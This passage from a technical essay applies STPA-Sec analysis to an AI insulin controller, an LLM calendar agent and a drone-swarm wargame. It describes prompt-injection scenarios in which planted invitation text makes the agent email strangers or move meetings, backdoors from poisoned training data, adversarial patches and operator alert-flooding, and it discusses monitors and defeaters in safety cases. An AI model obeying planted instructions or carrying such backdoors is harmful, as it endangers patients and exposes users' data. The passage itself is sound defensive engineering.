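A controller that retrains itself on each patient's readings skips all these stages. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for them. For an insulin controller, the safest boundary is to keep the network's weights fixed and let the system adjust only one number that an engineer can check.

That number could be the patient's sensitivity, which is how far one unit of insulin lowers glucose. Suppose false readings cause the system to keep raising doses, and a daily limit allows increases of 2 per cent a day. After 35 days, the doses would have doubled without breaking the limit. The dosing service should therefore also keep the sensitivity estimate within 20 per cent of a value that the clinician sets. If that value is 50 mg/dL per unit, the estimate can't fall below 40. To lower glucose by 100 mg/dL,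 the system would then give at most 2.5 units instead of 2, which would take the patient 25 mg/dL below the target. The clinician can decide whether that error is tolerable.

The company that runs the calendar agent usually buys its language model from a developer and has no control over the training data. It can still require a fixed version of the model, repeat its tests before switching to a new version, and keep the old one available as long as the developer offers it.

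The agent may also learn in service without any change to its weights. If it saves notes for later tasks, an instruction planted in one invitation could stay in the notes and affect a meeting weeks later. Labels like those in FIDES should stay attached to stored notes, so a note based on an untrusted invitation is still labelled untrusted when the agent reads it again.

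## Checking the full set of constraints

No analyst can prove that a list of loss scenarios is complete, so the derivation has no natural end. Analysts can reasonably stop when every known scenario leads to a constraint, the constraints don't defeat one another, and a fresh attempt to attack the system turns up only scenarios that the constraints already stop. Someone with authority must also have accepted the remaining risk.

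### Tracing every scenario and every constraint

Carlucci and colleagues label every hazard with the losses it leads to and every constraint with the hazard it prevents. An analyst can label unsafe control actions and loss scenarios in the same way, then trace from scenarios to constraints to find scenarios that no constraint prevents, and trace back to find constraints with no recorded purpose. Such a constraint may be a leftover that blocks useful commands, or it may prevent a scenario that nobody wrote down, so the analyst should find out why it is there before deleting it.

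Every constraint also needs an owner, a grade and a test. The owner is the person who is responsible for the constraint and can change it, while the component only implements it. The table traces eight scenarios from the insulin system and the calendar agent.

| Loss scenario | Constraint | Owner | Grade | Test | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker on the network raises the glucose readings | The dosing service must discard any reading without a valid, recent signature from the patient's meter | Manufacturer's head of security | Externally enforced | Send altered, repeated and late readings | Interference with the sensor can make the meter sign a false value |
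| The model commands too much insulin, for whatever reason | The pump must refuse any dose that takes the total over the patient's cap | Pump maker for the mechanism, clinician for the number | Externally enforced | Command doses above the cap, including after a restart and a clock change | A dose below the cap can still be dangerous when glucose is low |
| The readings correctly show low glucose, and the model commands a large dose | For readings from 2 to 4 millimoles per litre, the model must command at most 2.5 units | Head of the manufacturer's model team | Proved | Repeat the proof for every release | The proof covers neither false readings nor a series of doses |
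| Poisoned records give the model a backdoor | The model must contain no backdoor | Manufacturer's release manager | Aspiration | None that would settle it | A trigger can cause any dose the cap allows |
| The agent describes a private event in an email | The mail server must refuse any message from the agent that does not fit the fixed template | Mail administrator | Externally enforced | Submit messages with extra text in every field | Colleagues may guess the reason from which meetings move |
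| A planted instruction makes the agent email a stranger | The mail server must refuse any recipient who was not an attendee before the agent's task began | Mail administrator | Externally enforced | Add a stranger to the meeting during the task, then try to email them | An attacker who already attends the meeting gets the notice |
| The agent moves a meeting without telling anyone | The calendar server must send attendees a notice within a minute of any change | Calendar administrator | Externally enforced while the server runs | Move a meeting, then stop the agent at once | The notice may arrive late or go unread |
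| A planted instruction makes the agent move a meeting | The calendar server must hold every change to a client meeting until the user approves it | Head of the team that runs the agent | Statistical, because users can approve a harmful change | Measure how many harmful requests users catch | Users may approve out of habit, and internal meetings move without approval |

Sorting the table by component shows which constraints could fail together. An intruder who controls the mail server defeats both email constraints. The pump's cap limits the harm in all four insulin rows, so if a software update weakened the cap, the analyst would have to reconsider the residual risk in each row. For a loss as serious as death, each scenario should therefore lead to at least two constraints that don't depend on the same component or assumption.

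The table contains only scenarios that somebody thought of. Carlucci and colleagues point out that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. A company can estimate how many scenarios are missing by having two analysts work separately and comparing their lists. Suppose one finds 30 scenarios, the other finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The first analyst found 18 of the second's 24, or 75 per cent. If that analyst also found 75 per cent of all scenarios, there are about 40 in total. The two lists together contain 36, so about four are missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because analysts with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

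### A wargame on a drone system

An opponent may find what two cooperative analysts both missed. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes an exercise run at the Software Engineering Institute. The system was a drone swarm that monitored the perimeter of a military base. A computer-vision model detected people, and an AI agent turned one operator's intentions into mission commands and passed alerts back to the operator.

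The defenders used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose mitigations. The attackers had incomplete knowledge of the design, so they changed the method. They chose the losses they wanted to cause and worked out five responsibilities that such a system would need, including avoiding obstacles and recognising what to report. They derived unsafe control actions from these, then attacks that would work on many possible designs. The defenders' system had all five responsibilities.

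Both teams listed the same four losses but ranked them differently. The defenders put loss of life first and loss of sensitive information last, while the attackers put sensitive information first and the defence of the base second. The teams' hazards also mostly matched, but the defenders missed one, a drone becoming uncontrollable.

The attackers proposed 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant to the system. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of the 21. Three attacks succeeded, seven partly succeeded and 11 failed. Since only ten had any success, at least one of the unanticipated attacks must have failed.

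Walsh and colleagues work through three attacks, all aimed at the same unsafe control action, in which a drone issues no alert when an unidentified person is present:

- **Disguise.** The system must not raise alerts about the base's own troops, so the attackers dressed as them. The defenders had planned for friendly troops to wear AprilTags, which are printed square markers that a camera can read. The attack failed.
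- **Adversarial patch.** The attackers wore printed patterns designed to hide them from the vision model. The defenders had considered adversarial training and processing the images to weaken the patch. The teams could not settle the outcome without practical tests.
- **Diversion.** A drone leaves its route to investigate anything ambiguous, so the attackers created ambiguous signals away from the real intrusion. The defenders had no mitigation, and the attack succeeded.

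I would record the first result on the condition that the attacker has only a uniform. An AprilTag is a printed pattern, so someone who photographs one can print a copy and get past the mitigation. A signed radio tag would protect against more attackers.

The drone investigated as its designers intended, so the diversion did not require an error by any model. A possible constraint is that a drone may leave its route only when another drone covers its section. Another attack on the list triggers investigations by two drones at once, and would test whether there are enough drones to meet that constraint.

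One exercise like this can reveal where a careful analysis has gaps, but not how often attacks on such a system succeed, because 10 out of 21 depends on which attacks one team happened to propose. Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec enables defenders to anticipate attacks, but no other team defended the same system by another method, so nobody knows whether such a team would have anticipated fewer than ten. Both sides also used forms of STPA, so they may have missed the same kinds of attack. The results come from slides that omit the teams' sizes, the time they had and the criteria for success, and list only 20 of the 21 attacks. The call for practical tests of the patch suggests that the teams judged outcomes by argument, without flying any drones.

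An analyst can still copy the procedure. The analyst enters each successful attack in the table as a new loss scenario, adds the resulting constraints, and then repeats the exercise, preferably with different attackers.

### Constraints as new targets

Every constraint gives some component a new command, such as discarding a reading or switching to a backup, that an adversary can try to trigger at the wrong time. The wargame's attackers proposed triggering the drones' fail-safes through sensor failures, jamming their radio links, and overwhelming the operator with alerts.

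A fail-safe that lands a drone when its sensors fail protects the drone, but it leaves part of the perimeter unwatched. An attacker who cares most about getting into the base would be glad to trigger it. The analyst should therefore check each fallback against every loss, including those it was not meant to prevent, and apply the four categories of unsafe control action to the fallback itself. For the insulin system's backup dosing plan, the results could be:

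- The plan starts when it isn't needed, because an attacker jams the meter's signal.
- The plan doesn't start when it should. If the app waits for three missed readings in a row, an attacker can block two, let one through, and repeat.
- The plan ends too early, because the attacker stops jamming for a few minutes.
- The plan lasts too long, and the patient runs out of test strips.

A fallback that relies on people can also weaken over time. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, recommends fail-safes that return to conventional automation or manual control. It also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. A patient who has not worked out a dose for two years may have the same problem,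 so the clinic should have the patient practise the backup plan regularly.

Identity checks can let an attacker deny service. Suppose the dosing service removes a meter from the patient's account after ten invalid signatures. An attacker could then send ten false messages in the meter's name and cut off the real one. The service should discard any message without a valid signature and never let it change which meters the service trusts.

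An operator can check only a limited number of alerts. Suppose one operator supervises 12 drones and needs two minutes to check an alert, which allows 30 an hour. If decoys make each drone raise five false alerts an hour, 60 arrive. After an hour, 30 are waiting, and an alert about a real intruder will wait another hour if the operator takes them in order. Sorting the alerts by the vision model's confidence would let an attacker with a patch push the real alert to the back of the queue. It would be safer to merge alerts from the same place and call a second operator whenever the queue exceeds ten minutes' work.

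CISA advises operators to compare the rate of false alarms with the rate of true ones. With three false alerts a day and one real intrusion a month, operators would see about 90 false alerts for each real one, even without an attacker. Richard and colleagues describe a related problem in military planning, where an AI system's pace, rather than the size of the staff, determines how many recommendations each officer has to check. They advise measuring how often officers reject a recommendation and recording why, since officers who approve nearly everything effectively hand the decision to the system.

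### When two constraints conflict

Two constraints conflict if, in some state, both apply and a component can't obey both. Eight constraints make 28 pairs and 30 make 435, but the analyst can start with pairs that concern the same command. It is best to check for conflicts early. According to a white paper from fortiss, a German research institute, security engineers propose requirements without considering their effect on the safety case, and teams often combine safety and security only late in development, when fewer solutions are available.

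Consider two constraints on the insulin pump:

1. The pump must ignore any command that lacks a valid signature from the patient's phone.
2. The pump must stop delivering insulin within five seconds when anyone caring for the patient requests it.

Security engineers would write the first constraint to keep attackers out, and clinicians would write the second for emergencies. The two conflict when the patient is unconscious with low glucose, the phone is locked, and a paramedic needs to stop the pump. The pump would have to reject the paramedic's stop command to satisfy the first constraint and accept it to satisfy the second.

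The manufacturer could give every paramedic a master key, but an attacker who stole one could then command doses on every pump. It could let the pump accept unsigned stop commands by radio, but then anyone nearby with a transmitter could cut off a patient's insulin.

A better solution is a physical stop button on the pump that works without any identity check and can only stop delivery. The first constraint then applies only to radio commands and the second only to the button, so they cannot conflict in any state. The patient restarts the pump with a signed command. Someone who can touch the pump could still stop it, but they could also stop delivery by pulling out the tube. Someone might also press the button by accident, so the pump must sound an alarm until the patient restarts delivery or confirms the stop.

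This works because stopping insulin is much safer over the next few minutes than delivering too much. It would not work for a drone, because stopping its motors in flight makes it fall.

### Comparing the set with outside demands

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. It does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

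- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

The later date applies to the insulin system. MedTech Europe, an industry association, reports that medical technologies remain subject to both the AI Act and the medical device rules. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a guide to the official advice, explains that most AI devices that need an independent assessor's approval count as high-risk. A model that sets insulin doses almost certainly belongs to that group. The requirements could still change, because the amended Act lets the Commission limit some of them where product law already gives equal protection.

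The calendar agent is probably not high-risk. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), software used only for assistance or convenience no longer counts as a "safety component" unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

The full text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page deals separately with faults and attacks. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and resist outsiders who try to alter their outputs. Machine-learning researchers often treat the two together. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that their research on robustness covers unwanted changes in a model's output from both adversarial and non-adversarial causes. An STPA-Sec constraint set also treats faults and attacks together, since one dose cap limits the harm from both.

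CISA's guidance is voluntary and written for the owners of critical infrastructure, but a manufacturer can use it as a second checklist. The table compares some of CISA's recommendations with the constraints derived so far.

| Outside demand | What the derived set contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15: measures against data poisoning, where appropriate | Limits on new patients per clinic, separate test data, and the dose cap | Nothing obvious |
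| Article 15: measures against inputs designed to cause mistakes, where appropriate | Signed readings, an independent glucose check, and the dose cap | Nothing obvious |
| Article 15: protection against feedback loops in systems that keep learning | Fixed weights between releases | A check on how the old model's doses affect the data for the next one |
| Article 15: accuracy figures in the instructions for use | Nothing | A stated accuracy, with the patients and conditions it applies to |
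| CISA: thresholds for returning to non-AI control | A backup dosing plan for missing readings | A threshold for poor dosing when the readings are fine |
| CISA: a separate identity for the AI in logs | Nothing | Calendar records that distinguish the agent's changes from the user's |

The comparison reveals gaps in the constraints. If the old model gives one group of patients too little insulin, a new model trained to imitate the doses in their records will repeat the mistake, even if every reading has a valid signature. The manufacturer should therefore include patients whose clinicians chose their doses in both the training and test data. For the calendar agent, a separate identity would let the company find and undo everything the agent did after reading a malicious invitation.

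Neither document can replace the derivation. Like "the model shall be robust", "as resilient as possible" does not specify the responsible component, the adversary or the test. Standards should eventually supply some of these details, but the European Commission has acknowledged that the European standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline. Until a standard exists, a manufacturer has to argue that its own evidence is appropriate, and a table that links each loss to a tested constraint is a good basis for that argument.

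### Recording what remains

A safety or security case presents the argument that a system is acceptable. Richard and colleagues divide it into claims, evidence, and an argument connecting them. An aspiration has no supporting evidence, so it should not appear in the case as a claim. The analyst can record it as an assumption that someone monitors, or treat it as a reason to give the system less authority.

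Engineers call a reason to doubt such an argument a defeater. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the defeaters of an example safety case in a table, with a status, a residual risk and sometimes a possible remedy for each. In one entry, restricting which teams may use an AI agent creates a risk that forbidden use goes undetected. This defeater is listed as open, with a moderate residual risk and monitoring as a possible remedy.

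Papers disagree somewhat about what an open defeater implies. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* says that an open defeater is not evidence that the case will fail. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) is stricter, and holds that nobody can accept the residual risks of a case with unmitigated defeaters. It requires a risk assessment of any remaining doubt to be made, communicated and accepted. I think the stricter rule is right for a system that can kill someone. An open defeater is acceptable while engineers are building the system, but not once patients start using it.

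*Defeater Cards* (2026) requires monitoring wherever mitigation is infeasible, along with a procedure for what happens when the monitor detects a violation. For the aspiration that the calendar agent must ignore planted instructions, the record could be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Planted instructions will rarely make the agent move an internal meeting, and the user will notice and reverse any such move within a day |
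| Monitor | The calendar server sends the user a daily list of every move, and a tester sends an invitation with a harmless planted instruction every week |
| Owner | The head of the team that runs the agent, who can withdraw its tools |
| Trigger for review | A harmful move, a test instruction that the agent obeys, a new model version or a new tool |
| Response | The agent may only propose changes until the review is complete |
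| Expiry | Six months after approval, even if nothing has gone wrong |

The server writes the daily list because a planted instruction could make the agent leave out a move. The expiry date follows Richard and colleagues' recommendation that residual uncertainty have an owner and conditions under which its acceptance lapses.

Assumptions can also become false gradually. A presentation from the Flight Safety Foundation (2018) attributes accidents to assumptions that were wrong from the start or became wrong later, and recommends choosing indicators for each assumption and planning what to do when they change. Carlucci and colleagues describe how this could happen with a company's coding agent. Exceptions to its permissions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and the reviewers' time stays the same while the amount of code grows. Each change looks reasonable,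 but together they weaken the safeguards. A new model can also make the monitors' settings outdated overnight. Carlucci and colleagues inferred these patterns from public documents rather than observing them, but the indicators they suggest are easy to collect, such as the number and age of exceptions and the time between an alert and a response.

The owner must have the power to act on a trigger. In the public documents, Carlucci and colleagues found a named role that could expand an AI system's deployment but none that could reduce it. If the head of the calendar team needs three approvals to withdraw `update_event`, the response listed in the table will come too late.

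A monitored assumption is suitable only if the monitor can detect the problem while someone can still correct it. For example, the user can move a meeting back, but no one can recall an email that reveals a medical appointment, and an overdose caused by a backdoor may kill the patient before anyone reads a report. For the last two scenarios, the analyst should reduce the system's authority by restricting the agent to its template and lowering the pump's cap until the clinician can accept the worst dose it allows.
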